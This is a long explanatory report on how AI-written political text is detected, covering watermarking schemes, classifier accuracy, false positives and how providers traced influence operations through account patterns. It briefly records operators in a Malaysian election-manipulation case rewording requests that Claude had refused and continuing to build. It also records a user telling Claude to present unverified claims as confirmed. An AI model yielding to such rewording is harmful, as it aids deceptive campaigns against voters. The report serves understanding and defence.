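The false positive rate of a watermark test can be calculated, whereas the rates for likelihood tests and supervised classifiers have to be estimated from samples of human writing. The calculation assumes that each token is independent evidence, which isn't true of repetitive text. If "bond" is green after "school", someone who writes "school bond" thirty times produces thirty green tokens. Counting each pair of tokens only once solves this.

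When Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small model write 200-token news passages, about 80% of the tokens were green, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. In most of the missed passages, the model had little choice of wording, for instance because it was reproducing text from its training data.

### The watermarks now in use

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 with its own method, SynthID-Text, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. SynthID-Text holds a tournament between possible next tokens instead of pushing the model towards a green list. As *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) explains, the software draws candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely token can appear more than once. It then combines each candidate with the preceding few tokens and a secret key to get a 0 or a 1. The candidates compete in pairs,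 where a 1 beats a 0 and chance decides ties. The winners compete in further rounds, each with a different key, until one token is left.

With two keys, there are four candidates. After "The bond is too", they might be "costly", "expensive", "costly" and "steep". Suppose the key for round one gives "costly" and "steep" a 1 and "expensive" a 0. "Costly" beats "expensive" in the first pair, and "steep" wins its tie with the other "costly" by chance. If the key for round two gives "steep" a 1 and "costly" a 0, the model writes "steep". To check a text, the detector recomputes the 1s and 0s for each token and averages them. The average is about one half in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

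The tournament can't introduce a word the model would never have used, because every candidate comes from the model's own probabilities. Google tested the watermark on part of Gemini's traffic, and Anthropic reports that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference.

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text with a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 watermarked models, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, though the watermark may be unreliable in six older ones under some developer settings. Anthropic adopted the watermark to comply with EU law but applies it worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

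OpenAI announced its own watermarking method, textGrain, in October 2026. It marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, but developers anywhere can turn the watermark on for their own apps. At each step in generating text, the system prepares several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities, and a key determines which one to use. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊晓丽, 2026), an article in China Science Daily, gives a simplified example from Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical paper. In the example, the model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the chance is still 50%, but someone who knows the key can check whether a text favors the words that key makes more likely.

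The model still chooses randomly after the key has selected a version. Some earlier watermarks left no randomness at this point, so repeating a prompt could produce less varied answers. A stronger watermark is easier to detect but generally allows less variety, and OpenAI built textGrain to control that trade-off. The French AI company Mistral published another watermark on 2 December, and its *Keyrings and TextOrca* also presents the watermark as a way to preserve variety.

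All these marks are in the words the model chose. If Claude translates a candidate's speech, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the watermark even though the candidate wrote the original. If Claude only corrects the punctuation, it may change too little for the watermark to be detectable. A positive result therefore means Claude probably processed the text at some point. It doesn't identify the user or show what the user asked for.

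### Who can run a detector

| Method | What it needs | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT in its original form | Token probabilities from the suspected generator | The provider, or anyone if the model is open |
| Binoculars | Two similar open models | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Supervised classifier | Labelled human and machine text, preferably from current models | Whoever trained it, and their customers |
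| Watermark detector | A mark added during writing, and the key | The provider, and anyone it gives access to |
| Search of stored conversations | The provider's logs | The provider |

A social media platform could run Binoculars or a trained classifier on every post, and a newspaper could pay for a service such as Pangram. Neither organisation can check for a watermark without help from the model's provider. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some other organisations. OpenAI considers applications for its text detector only from research, academic and similar institutions, so a newspaper would probably not qualify. Each company's detector finds only that company's watermark.

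Without a key, it's hard even to tell whether a model has a watermark. Desyatirikov repeatedly asked Claude Fable 5.1 to finish a sentence with one of four words. A watermark should favour certain words after certain contexts, whatever the rest of the sentence contains. Ten versions of the test found nothing, although Anthropic says the model marks its text. A redesigned test with almost 5,000 responses found a large shift that did not appear in two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Claude refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across contexts, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance.

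Desyatirikov retested the two comparison models in November, after Anthropic had added watermarks to them. Only one now showed a similar shift. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation, but a different model without a watermark had produced a shift just as large. The test also drew on a model that would answer thousands of prompts, while an editor with a single letter has far less to work with.

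A provider can often search its own logs instead of using a detector. If it has stored the conversation that produced the 200 posts about the bond, an exact match with any distinctive post would identify the account, the date and the original request. That match is much stronger evidence than a detector's score, and the request can show whether the user asked for invented residents.

The logs don't help if the provider deleted the conversation or never stored it, or if the text came from another company's model. A watermark still works after the provider has deleted the conversation, and it lets a fact-checker test a text without seeing anyone's private chats. A provider may also want to scan huge numbers of web pages for its own output. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give one reason, which is to keep machine text out of the training data for future models.

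### Accuracy on long, unedited text

Detectors work best on unedited text of at least a few hundred words written entirely by a model. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, Gehring and Paaßen (2025) came close to these conditions. They compared student essays of up to 320 words, written before ChatGPT, with essays that GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B wrote on the same tasks. RoBERTa, trained on essays from one collection and tested on another, had an AUROC of 0.998. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 99.8% of the machine essays.

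| Method and source | Text | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier (Gehring and Paaßen) | Student essays, up to 320 words | 5% | 99.8% |
| Binoculars (Janga and Zhan) | 200 tokens of encyclopedia, news or review text | 5% | 59% |
| Simple likelihood test (Janga and Zhan) | The same passages | 5% | 36% |
| textGrain watermark (樊晓丽) | 400 tokens on psychology | 1% (target) | about 95% |
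| textGrain watermark (樊晓丽) | 200 tokens on psychology | 1% (target) | about 80% |
| Keyrings watermark (Mistral) | Mistral's own tests | 0.1% | 91–95% |

RoBERTa has the highest recall in the table but also one of the highest false positive rates. Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 long letters, 100 of them from chatbots. At the rates in the table, RoBERTa would flag nearly all of the 100 but also 45 of the 900 human letters, so almost a third of its flags would be wrong. If all 100 chatbot letters had OpenAI's watermark and were 400 tokens long, a textGrain detector would find 95 and wrongly flag only nine human letters. If only 40 had the watermark, it would find about 38 of them and miss almost all of the other 60, because its recall applies only to watermarked text.

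Detection also depends on the text's subject and language. OpenAI tested textGrain on 500 prompts about many topics, translated into all 24 official EU languages. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector recognised 69% of the Spanish texts and 42% of the Romanian ones, though OpenAI can strengthen the watermark in languages where detection is weak. OpenAI also found that textGrain detected at least as much watermarked text as SynthID-Text, but both this comparison and Mistral's figures come from developers testing their own products.

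Likelihood tests improve with more text, but slowly. Janga and Zhan derive a formula in which the necessary length grows with the inverse square of the gap between human and machine scores, so halving the gap quadruples the text needed. They estimate that the simple likelihood test would need about 1,100 tokens (more than 800 words, longer than most letters to the editor) to catch 80% of machine passages at a false positive rate of 5%.

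## Why detection is weak on political text

The best detectors are now very accurate on long, unedited text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram 4.1 and several general-purpose models on 36,427 documents averaging about 750 words. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written documents. Of 9,687 human-written English documents, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram and another for Google DeepMind, but other recent tests also find very few false positives on long text.

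Much political persuasion comes in posts of one or two sentences, and detection accuracy falls sharply when a text is that short. It also falls when the text comes from an unfamiliar model, or when a person and a model both worked on it.

### Short posts

Each token supplies only a little evidence, so a detector has much less to go on in a short post than in a full-length letter. Trokhymovych and colleagues sorted their Reddit and Telegram messages by length and measured the AUROC for each group:

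| Detector | Up to 50 characters | 50–150 characters | Over 150 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on similar messages | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Binoculars | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The trained classifier did well even on the shortest messages, but the same two models had written its training and test messages in the same way. It did much worse on bots from other sources. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which were not trained on similar messages, were not much better than guessing on the shortest ones.

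Short posts can also lead to more false accusations if the detector keeps a cut-off that someone chose for longer text. Janga and Zhan call this threshold drift. A likelihood test averages a score over all the tokens in a passage, and an average over few tokens varies more, just as ten coin tosses come up 70% heads far more often than 200 tosses do. If the typical human score is the same at every length, the false positive rate at *n* tokens is

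false positive rate = 1 − Φ(*z* × √(*n*/*n*₀))

Here *n*₀ is the passage length used to set the cut-off, and *z* is the distance between the cut-off and the average human score at that length, in standard deviations. Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*. If the false positive rate is 1% at 200 tokens, *z* is 2.33. At 50 tokens the square root is one half, so the cut-off is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and the test flags 12% of human passages. At 10 tokens it flags 30%.

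Real detectors only partly followed this pattern. With a cut-off meant to flag 5% of human passages at 200 tokens, Binoculars flagged 17% at 50 tokens and 29% at 10. By contrast, the simple likelihood test flagged only 1% at 10 tokens. Very short human passages are less predictable to a model, so fewer of them crossed the cut-off, but the test also became worse at catching machine text.

A separate cut-off for each length keeps the false positive rate at about 5%, but the detectors then miss most machine-written passages. Binoculars caught 29% of them at 100 tokens, 22% at 50 and 11% at 10. The simple likelihood test caught 3.7% at 10 tokens, less than the 5% that random flagging would catch. Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts about the school bond, each about 50 tokens long, and 100 of them come from a chatbot. At these rates, Binoculars would flag about 22 of the chatbot's posts and 45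 of the 900 that people wrote, so about two out of three flags would be wrong.

Janga and Zhan propose letting the detector decline to answer. The operator sets a minimum recall, and the system estimates the detector's recall at each length from passages whose origin is known. If even the upper end of that estimate is below the minimum, the system returns "insufficient evidence at this length". With a minimum of 80%, none of their three detectors could give a verdict at any length up to 200 tokens. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars could, and only at 200 tokens. The rule doesn't make short posts detectable, but it stops an editor from treating a guess as a finding. The tests didn't include political posts, so the minimum length may differ for them.

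### Unfamiliar models

Someone running an influence operation can use a private fine-tuned model, meaning one trained further on a particular kind of writing, instead of a well-known chatbot. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) studied how fine-tuning affects detection. They generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, and compared them with posts people wrote on X before March 2022.

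The table shows how often detectors and human readers were right about posts from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the posts in the detector tests came from people, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Who or what judged the posts | Ordinary GPT-4o | Private fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on posts from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
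| Binoculars, with its published cut-off | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The top row shows the ideal case, where the detector's developers know which model wrote the posts and have thousands of examples from it. An outsider's situation is closer to the GPTZero row, where accuracy fell from nearly 95% to chance. Training a detector on the ordinary version of a model hardly helped, since such detectors were right about the fine-tuned versions only 50 to 56% of the time.

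The researchers recruited 250 people online to test whether humans could spot posts that fool software. The participants did slightly better than chance on the private model's posts, but not by enough to be useful to a moderator.

These figures may be out of date for commercial detectors, which have improved since 2025. But the researchers didn't try to evade detection, so a determined operator might be harder to detect.

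New public models can cause a similar problem for a while. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that the share of AI-rewritten scientific abstracts Pangram missed depended strongly on which model had rewritten them. Pangram labelled as many as four in five rewrites by a model called Muse-Glimmer "fully human-written". Recall measured on last year's models is therefore a poor guide to recall on text from a campaign that has just switched to a new one.

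### Unfamiliar subjects

Detectors also do worse on kinds of text that their developers didn't anticipate, and even ordinary differences in genre matter. In Janga and Zhan's data, a single cut-off for 50-token passages flagged about 5% of human text overall, but 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news.

Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, tested a harder case with posts about earthquakes, hurricanes and other disasters. These posts aren't political, but like many political posts, they are short, informal and full of hashtags and place names. They started with 3,000 real posts and made three more versions of each. In the first, a model corrected only the spelling and grammar. In the second, a model wrote a new post from the same facts. The third added some fear, sadness, anger or hope to the model's new post. The posts averaged about 15 words.

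Fourteen combinations of detection method and language model had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.52, so none was meaningfully better than guessing. The researchers used posts about other disasters to choose cut-offs that should have flagged 5% of human posts. The detector with the highest recall caught 3.6% of AI posts and flagged 5.5% of human ones. A detector designed for social media flagged 39% of AI posts and 38% of human ones. The models in this test were small and fairly old. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that current models would do better, but the documents in that study were about 50 times as long.

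Training on disaster posts raised the social media detector's AUROC from 0.52 to 0.82, but part of that gain seems to have come from traces left by data cleaning. Zhou and Zhan built a crude classifier that used only seven surface features, such as hashtags and word count. On the comparison between original human posts and plain AI posts, its AUROC was 0.78, against 0.73 for the trained detector. The most informative feature was a stray "RT", the old abbreviation for "retweet", which cleaning had left in 11% of the AI posts and almost none of the human ones. When the researchers removed such traces and retrained the detector, its AUROC on that comparison fell to 0.59.

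The detector had partly learned how the researchers assembled their data. This can happen with any test set that takes its human posts from a platform and its AI posts from a laboratory, so a platform needs to run the same kind of check before relying on a high score on political posts.

### Polished, translated and rewritten text

In 7% of Zhou and Zhan's sets, the human post with corrected grammar matched the post that a model wrote from the facts word for word. There are few ways to report a death toll in a dozen words. One copy counts as human and the other as AI, so no detector that uses only the text can be right about both.

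In longer texts, human and AI wording differs, but it is less clear which texts should count as AI-written. Gehring and Paaßen defined eight levels of AI help with student essays, from none to essays written entirely by a model. Their RoBERTa classifier separated the two extremes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. The AUROC fell to 0.876 when they replaced the untouched human essays with ones in which a model had made small improvements to grammar and style, and to 0.710 when they used human essays that a model had rewritten while keeping the content. At a false positive rate of 5%, the classifier caught 52% of fully AI-written essays when the corrected essays counted as human, and 30% when the rewritten ones did.

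Light correction seems to matter less on social media. In Zhou and Zhan's test, it barely changed the detectors' scores, partly because the model left about half of the posts unchanged. Adding emotion to an AI post sometimes changed the score more, although a machine had written both versions. One detector caught 3.0% of the plain AI posts and 1.1% of the emotional ones.

Researchers and companies also disagree about how to classify human writing that a model has polished. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose. In one of their collections, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold, so the researchers left Pangram out of this part of the comparison. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose in 96.5% of fully AI-written texts and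 81% of texts where a person supplied the ideas and a model the wording. Some of its misses would count as correct under Pangram's definition.

A resident might write a letter about the bond in Spanish and ask a chatbot to translate it into English. The claims are all hers, although the model chose the English words. Her neighbour might ask the same chatbot for the best arguments against the bond and then write a letter in his own words. A detector that judges the prose should flag her letter and pass his, although hers contains more of its author's own thinking. The editor first has to decide whether the newspaper objects to machine wording, machine ideas or false signatures. Neither signature here is false, since both residents exist and stand behind their letters, but the editor can't establish that by analysing the wording.

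### People wrongly flagged

In May 2026, the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations of using AI. Desai and colleagues recount that the magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for doing so. The author was later cleared of misconduct. In politics, a false accusation can also shut a person out of the debate, as when a platform removes a genuine resident's post as machine-made.

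Commercial detectors now rarely mistake long human texts for entirely AI-written ones. In the test on scientific abstracts, Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from several genres and found no false positives, although a sample that small can't rule out a rate of 1.5%.

False positive rates are higher if a "mixed" verdict also counts as AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. The detectors labelled few of them "AI", but Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" verdicts counted too. GPTZero's rose tenfold when its low-confidence verdicts counted as well. An organisation that punishes any AI help therefore can't rely on the low false positive rates for the "AI" label alone.

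Freely available detectors vary far more. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that detectors were more likely to flag English by non-native speakers than by native speakers. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), Park, Jeong and Kim followed this up with 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers, each before and after editing by a native speaker. One of the three works for the editing company that supplied the documents. The table gives false positive rates for documents from 2018 to 2022, before AI writing was common.

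| Detector | Original | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Simple likelihood test | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Rates near 100% mostly show that the default cut-off was useless for academic prose. The study also has no comparison group of native speakers, so it doesn't measure how much worse non-native writers fare. Its strength is that both versions of a document have the same author and content, so any difference in their scores must come from the editing. If non-native English generally looked like machine text, editing should have lowered the scores. It lowered them for MAGE, a supervised classifier, but raised them for Fast-DetectGPT. The 2023 finding was a warning about the detectors of that time, and whether it applies now depends on the detector.

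A low false positive rate isn't enough to recommend a detector, because a detector that flags almost nothing will also have one. Binoculars flagged almost none of the academics' texts, but with the same published cut-off it flagged only 1.8% of AI-written disaster posts, compared with 1.4% of human-written ones.

### A mathematical limit

Better engineering can fix some of these failures, but there is a limit that it can't remove. The limit depends on how different machine text and human text are, which mathematicians measure with the total variation distance, or TV. For any set of texts, one can compare the chance that a machine's text falls in the set with the chance that a person's text does. TV is the largest difference that any set can produce:

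TV = max over all sets *A* of |*P*(machine text is in *A*) − *P*(human text is in *A*)|

It is 0 if machines and people produce every text with the same probability and 1 if no text could come from both. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues showed that no detector can do better than

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A detector's recall is the chance that machine text falls in the set of texts it flags, and its false positive rate is the chance that human text does. The total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text is the largest possible difference between these two chances for any set of texts, so recall can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, whatever the cut-off. The best possible ROC curve starts at a recall of TV, rises one-for-one with the false positive rate until recall reaches 1, and then stays there. The area under that curve is 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

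If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, even the best possible detector would catch at most 21% of machine texts.

The formula doesn't specify how large TV is for real text. Developers don't train chatbots only to imitate people, and the results on long documents show that current models still write quite differently. The formula therefore doesn't prove, as some people think, that detection will fail because models keep getting better at imitating people. A detector's AUROC also sets a minimum for TV. RoBERTa's overall AUROC of 0.97 on the Reddit and Telegram messages means that TV in that test was at least 0.75. The near-chance results on disaster posts don't prove that TV is small there, since a better detector might find differences that these detectors missed.

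Chakraborty and colleagues replied to the pessimistic reading in a paper on the possibilities of detection, which Janga and Zhan summarise. They argued that if a detector has many texts from one source, its AUROC can approach 1 as long as TV is above zero, because the differences add up. Suppose a detector flags 21% of machine posts and 1% of human posts, the best it could do in the example above. If it checks 50 posts from one source and the source is labelled a machine when at least four are flagged, this rule would catch 99.6% of machine sources and wrongly accuse about 0.2% of people.

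The reply holds only if the 50 posts are independent samples from the same source. Fifty slight variations on one post contain little more evidence than a single post. If a person writes half of the posts and a chatbot the rest, the calculation no longer applies. The 200 posts against the bond appear under 200 different names, so a platform would first need information from outside the text to link them. The reply also doesn't help an editor who has only one short letter.

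### Machine-written is not the same as deceptive

Suppose someone solved all of these problems and built a detector that was never wrong about authorship. It still couldn't tell an editor whether a political text is deceptive. The argument has four steps:

1. A political text is deceptive if its author or publisher uses it to mislead people, either about the facts or about who is speaking.
2. People can do this without AI, so machine authorship isn't necessary for deception.
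3. A machine can write text that misleads nobody, so machine authorship isn't sufficient for deception.
4. An AI-text detector, at its best, reports only whether a machine wrote the words. Its verdict therefore can't settle whether the text is deceptive.

The second step needs only one example, such as the sham institute in OpenAI's Russian case, which filled its website mainly with articles copied from elsewhere. Zhou and Zhan give another example for the second step, a person posting a false rumour about a disaster, and one for the third, an AI system accurately restating an official warning.

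Machine authorship can be a useful sign of deception without being infallible, but how useful depends on how common machine writing is among honest posts. Suppose 100 of 100,000 posts about the bond are deceptive, and machines wrote half of those and 8% of the honest ones. A perfect detector of AI text would flag 50 deceptive posts and nearly 8,000 honest ones. A flagged post would be about six times as likely to be deceptive as the average post, yet more than 99% of flagged posts would be honest. If machines wrote 40% of the honest posts, a flag would be almost no evidence of deception.

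Dawkins and colleagues make a better case for detection. Astroturfing, or fake grassroots campaigning, misleads people about how many others hold an opinion. The opinion itself needn't be false, so fact-checking won't expose the campaign, and machine authorship may be one of the few clues in the text. That applies to the 200 posts if everything they say about the bond is accurate. But a real resident may also ask a chatbot for help with a post. The campaign is deceptive because its residents don't exist, which a newspaper can check with a phone call. Dawkins and colleagues call detection one piece of evidence in a broader assessment.

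### AI text from real campaigns

One source of evidence on how much honest political writing is machine-generated is a study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, who looked for AI content from 12,977 US candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025 for offices from mayor to US senator. Their results from Pangram, an AI-text detector, cover 29,996 text samples from three sources, though not every candidate had all three.

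| Source | Text samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign websites | 12,206 | 7.5% |
| Posts on X | 15,714 | 8.2% |
| Emails | 2,076 | 3.7% |
| All text | 29,996 | 7.6% |

Detectable AI content, counting both text and images, rose significantly from 2024 to 2025 in races for the US House and state legislatures. Incumbents' campaigns produced about 20% less of it than challengers' did. This fits the idea that campaigns with fewer resources gain most from the tools, but the study didn't test that explanation, and better-funded campaigns used slightly more AI when other factors were held equal.

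Candidates almost never disclosed using AI. The researchers found one website that did, and no disclosures in a sample of 505 X posts with images their detector had flagged. Nearly half of US states have laws on AI content in elections, but most cover only "materially deceptive" content, so a chatbot's draft of a candidate's biography wouldn't normally need a label. Across all offices, candidates covered by such a law didn't use measurably less AI than others. Among federal candidates, those covered used somewhat less, though the researchers warn that this doesn't show the laws caused the difference.

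The study supports the third step of the argument, with some reservations. The texts come from official campaign channels, so readers know whose message they are getting even if they don't know that a machine helped write it. But Gueorguieva and colleagues didn't check whether the content was accurate or lawful. Some of it may have been misleading, and some voters may feel misled by the lack of disclosure. The third step doesn't require all of this content to be honest, however, and the more than 2,000 flagged texts very likely include some ordinary policy pages or biographies.

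The researchers warn that the detector's accuracy varies with length and genre. Pangram works best on texts of more than 100 words written in full sentences. The X posts averaged 125 tokens, or somewhat under 100 words, so their figure, the highest in the table, is also the least certain. The researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI, which makes false positives more likely, but they also expect to have missed some AI editing. Public spending records give a rough check. The detectors found no AI content from about half of the 129 candidates identified as having paid for AI tools. They didn't necessarily miss anything, because some of these candidates will have used the tools for tasks such as phone calls and transcription.

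### What detectors can still do

Detectors are better suited to measuring a large body of text than to judging one letter, because their errors can be corrected on average. If *s* is the true share of AI text, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false positive rate, the share it flags is *rs* + *f*(1 − *s*). Solving for *s* gives

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Pangram flagged 7.6% of the campaign study's samples overall. The true share of AI text would be 7.4% if Pangram caught 90% of it and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, but 4.7% if it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 5%. With nearly 30,000 samples, chance variation is only a fraction of a percentage point, so most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the detector's error rates on campaign text. A researcher can reduce that uncertainty by running the detector on campaign pages from before 2020, which people almost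 certainly wrote, and on new pages generated for the test.

Comparisons are safer than totals because a constant false positive rate can't explain why one group of candidates has a larger flagged share than another, or why the share rises over time. But recall may change. If many campaigns moved to a model whose text Pangram often misses, the flagged share would fall even if they used AI as much as before.

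For a single long text, a detector can help an editor decide what to check first. Some language models can also suggest which company's model wrote it. Desai and colleagues gave frontier models short stories, news articles and op-eds from 34 models and asked them to identify the company behind each one. The two best correctly identified 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A fact-checker could then ask the company named to look for its watermark. For texts from the other eight developers, many of whose models people can download and run privately, the frontier models were right no more than 35% of the time. They usually mistook text from the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude's.

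## Watching accounts instead of single messages

A detector can't link 200 posts with 200 different signatures to one author, but the company whose model wrote them may have all 200 stored under one account. It also has the requests, although these can look ordinary. Suppose an opponent of the school bond never mentions fake voters. They ask a chatbot to shorten a paragraph about property taxes, translate it into Spanish, list common first names and occupations in the county, and build a dashboard that counts likes. Translators, novelists and shop owners ask for the same things every day. The model has no good reason to refuse any of these requests, and a guard classifier that checks one message at a time has nothing to flag.

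Real operations also involve a lot of office work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator who fed pro-Russian stories to a local radio station also had Claude write employment contracts and job descriptions. In Kenya, someone drafted tweets and asked Claude to make them sound more natural, in batches of exactly 50. Many praised a minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices, an opinion any Kenyan might hold. The tweets were deceptive because one person had prepared them all to look like the views of ordinary citizens.

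### Signs that only an account shows

Repetition is easy to see across an account. The Kenyan operator used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops. A commercial network that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency told Claude to return every article in one fixed format, with an exact length and three or four internal links. It signed the results with the names of invented journalists. Its roughly 70 news sites looked independent but shared a hosting set-up, which let Anthropic connect them to one Claude account. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another.

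Some operators keep their instructions in a file that the model reads in every session. One operation, which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, used such a file to give Claude the same mission in hundreds of sessions. A single message from those sessions may look harmless because the operation's purpose is in the file.

None of these signs is proof, since marketing agencies write in batches, novelists invent people, and news agencies translate the same story many times. The signs are more useful in combination. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an influence operation, and that batches of posts are 20 times as common in those accounts as in others, invented personas 10 times and automated prompting 15 times. If the signs are independent, finding all three in an account multiplies the odds by 3,000 and raises the probability from 0.01% to about 23%. That justifies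 an investigator's time, but most such accounts would still be innocent. If the account's text also appears on a website with known links to an operation, and such a match is 100 times as common for operation accounts as for others, the probability rises to about 97%. In practice the signs overlap, since an agency that writes in batches probably automates its prompts too, so the real figures would be lower.

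### From a flag to a ban

Automated checks supply many of the leads. Anthropic trains its systems to detect signs that someone is planning a campaign, choosing its targets or writing its material, often before anything reaches the public.

Clio, a system that Anthropic introduced in 2024, looks for patterns across summaries of conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups that come from too few people, and a model describes the groups that remain. Clio found a network of accounts that used similarly structured prompts to produce search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules.

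Once a pattern looks suspicious, human investigators take over. The provider can't follow the text after the user copies it, so the investigators search for it online. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network. The user generated seven tweets from one prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

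Other leads come from outside the company. A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the operator in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to the one in Kenya. OpenAI began one of its own investigations with a lead from Meta and found an account, probably Russian, that wrote articles for African news sites. Many appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. Investigators found the name on 53 articles but not in Norway's national research archive or the university's library.

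After closing the accounts, the provider can share indicators, such as web addresses, account names and hosting details, so that other companies can look for the rest of the network. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes an early example. Microsoft had already reported some of the websites in an Iranian operation, and OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts used to write for them. Meta then used OpenAI's information to confirm that an Instagram account had Iranian connections.

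Shared material doesn't always prove a connection. In another case, an X account posted images that an earlier Chinese operation had also used, and OpenAI judged that this wasn't enough to link the two. People often copy images from one another, so investigators need evidence that unrelated accounts are less likely to share, such as a common server or the same unpublished draft.

### What operators built with Claude

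In the Malaysian case, Claude helped build a commercial platform for manipulating elections. Anthropic linked the platform to a technology company in Istanbul, which sold access to it. The platform profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, using census data and millions of voter records, and concentrated on disputes over race, religion and royalty. Claude also wrote dashboards for running about 1,000 fake accounts on X and rewrote articles for a fake outlet called Malaysia Pulse. One setting controlled how many artificial views each target received, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

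Claude refused some requests wholly or partly. It identified one document as material for political defamation, and its own research found no support for the operators' allegations against named people. The operators reworded some of the refused requests and kept building. Much of the remaining work was ordinary programming. A dashboard of likes and views is the same software whether the accounts behind it are real or fake, so refusals alone could probably have stopped only part of the project. Anthropic found the account through its internal detections. The operators' own documentation left little doubt about the project's purpose, advertising a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

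The Bangladeshi operation was much simpler. One person used a program that repeatedly asked Claude for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts, or about 100 sets. The Bengali stories supported the Awami League, which had lost power in 2024, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents. The operator meant them for video livestreams aimed at rural viewers with limited literacy, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

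Anthropic reports no refusals in this case, which is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores of recent Claude models on single election prompts. Perhaps the model couldn't check local news from Bangladesh and treated the stories as real events to write up. Anthropic found the operation through its own investigations. It doesn't name a decisive clue, but 100 packages in the same format, spread over 29 accounts, are very unlike ordinary use. Anthropic expects the operator to open new accounts, so it has built ways to detect the pattern itself.

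Claude can't produce images, so the operator probably took the image prompts to another company's model. That company may have seen only the image prompts, without the false stories the images illustrated.

The most ordinary requests came from four people who produced material for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova had Claude turn Moldovan and Romanian news into Russian articles. A contractor used it to write Spanish articles from Telegram posts, and an employee of a state-owned outlet used it for screen captions and voiceover scripts. Foreign news desks routinely do this kind of work, and an article under Sputnik's own name is propaganda that doesn't hide its source. The deception was in how the stories were distributed. The same story ran in a chain of outlets so that it seemed to be confirmed by several sources, and a supposedly independent Telegram channel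 presented Kremlin-aligned stories as local commentary.

Anthropic reports no refusals here either. In one case tied to Russian state media, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to present them as confirmed. Internal detections led Anthropic to the four accounts, and investigators compared Claude's output with published material. One Sputnik Africa post on X matched the output exactly.

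Anthropic argues that a model provider can often stop an operation before it goes public. In this case, however, the former editor had already spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers activity it stopped from December onwards, so the ban came at least two months after the vote.

### The plan against Sanae Takaichi

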